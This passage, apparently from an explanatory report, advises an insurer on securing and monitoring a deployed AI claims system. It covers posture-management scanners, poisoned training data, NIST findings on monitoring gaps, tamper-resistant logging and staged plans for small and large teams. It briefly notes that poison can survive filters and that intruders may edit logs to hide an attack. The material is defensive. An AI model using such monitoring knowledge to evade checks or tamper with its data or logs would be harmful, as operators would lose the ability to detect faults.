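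These tools can help a company find systems it has forgotten. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* says the company's product detects AI resources on Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker, Microsoft's Foundry and Google's equivalent platform. At the insurer, such a tool might find an old evaluation bucket full of real claims or show that too many accounts can write to the document store. The promise to find poisoned data is more doubtful, since carefully made poison has survived filters designed to catch it. A scanner can more reliably show who can alter the data.

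A posture tool would have been most useful before that Tuesday, when it could have exposed the permissions that let an intruder alter the store. It would not have detected the provider's update, because the hosted model's weights, routing and filters are on the provider's side, where a scanner using the insurer's credentials has no access. The tool also can't check whether the provider has deleted its copies of a claim.

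Singulr's *The Enterprise Buyer's Guide to AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* argues that cloud-focused tools also miss agents that developers run themselves, public chatbots, and AI features that are on by default in business software. Singulr sells a rival product, but it is right about public chatbots, because staff can use them without using the insurer's cloud.

Independent tests of these products are hard to find. G2, a software-review site, has published a buyer's guide based on user reviews and its writer's research, which can show whether customers like a tool but not how many problems it misses. The insurer could run its own trial by planting ten known faults in a test account, such as a public bucket, an unlogged endpoint and a key with excessive permissions. It should first check how many its existing tools find, because it would be paying for the extra detections.

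### Problems without a settled answer

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), collects monitoring difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant asked about commercial monitoring tools, "Has anyone assessed them?" The workshop comments are anonymous and come from organisers' notes, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not how common each difficulty is.

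Participants had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. A shared event record would solve much of this within the insurer, but the gateway and the model provider would still keep their own logs. Participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a decline in performance requires action. A single threshold based on average performance would suit the insurer poorly, because missing an injury matters more than missing a registration number. The insurer could track injuries separately and act on a much smaller decline there.

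Another problem is that correct answers for real cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The invented claims avoid this, but they will slowly become less like real ones, for example as more customers drive electric cars. Examiners' corrections would provide fresher evidence. However, Rao and colleagues report that people tend to ignore requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, so the insurer should also have someone check a random sample of summaries each month.

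The workshops reached no agreement on how often to test. One attendee asked whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. The insurer could reasonably run small tests on a schedule and fuller tests after an alarm, a release or a notice from the provider.

Others said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds something unusual. Xie suggests several responses, including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a feature. The insurer should decide in advance which of these it will use and who can order them, particularly if an alarm may come overnight.

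### When the log becomes a risk

A record that joins a person, a claim and a time is more revealing than the separate logs it came from. Removing names may not be enough to protect users' identities because, as Rao and colleagues note, timestamps and activity details can still help someone identify them. Privacy law or a contract may also prevent the insurer from sharing real logs with a provider, even when the logs would help explain a fault.

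A fuller log can also help an intruder, who may steal it to learn which accounts handle the most valuable data or edit it to hide an attack. The insurer should therefore send its logs to a separate cloud account where the application can add entries but not read or delete them, and set up an alarm that goes off if entries stop arriving.

Staff did not need the text of any real claim for the tests that separated the three causes on Tuesday. They used document numbers, token counts, hashes, access records and invented claims. This strengthens the case for storing real prompts only briefly, although their text would still help in some investigations, such as those into stolen model access.

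The insurer can use hashes to check whether two prompts were identical without storing either. A plain hash protects short pieces of data poorly, because an intruder could hash every possible registration number and look for a match. Computing the hashes with a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

### Where to start

For a small team, time is usually scarcer than storage or computing power. A team of two could work in this order:

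1. Repair exposed software, narrow permissions and set spending alerts.
2. Log every write to the training data and document store, and send the logs to a separate account.
3. Pin model versions, send providers' notices to a shared address, and record the six facts for every model call without the prompt text.
4. Write 50 invented claims and run them daily and after every known change.
5. Agree who can revoke credentials, roll back a release or switch to a backup model.
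6. Add the hourly change test, with the invented claims as its second stage.

The change test comes last even though it costs very little, because its alarms are useful only if someone has time to investigate them. A two-person team can probably do without a posture tool while it can still check every account itself.

A large team needs the same protections, but it may not know about all the systems it has to protect. Its order might be:

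1. Make an inventory of models, data stores, gateways and accounts, using a posture tool if one does well in a trial with planted faults.
2. Repair the most exposed systems and restrict who can change data, models and logging settings.
3. Require every application to produce the same event record, preferably by sending model calls through one well-protected gateway.
4. Sign datasets and models, and block releases that fail the checks.
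5. Run two-stage tests on every important endpoint, and have one group set the thresholds so that the total number of alarms stays manageable.
6. Negotiate notices of changes and a named technical contact with each major provider.
7. Plant harmless faults a few times a year and measure how long staff take to identify the cause.
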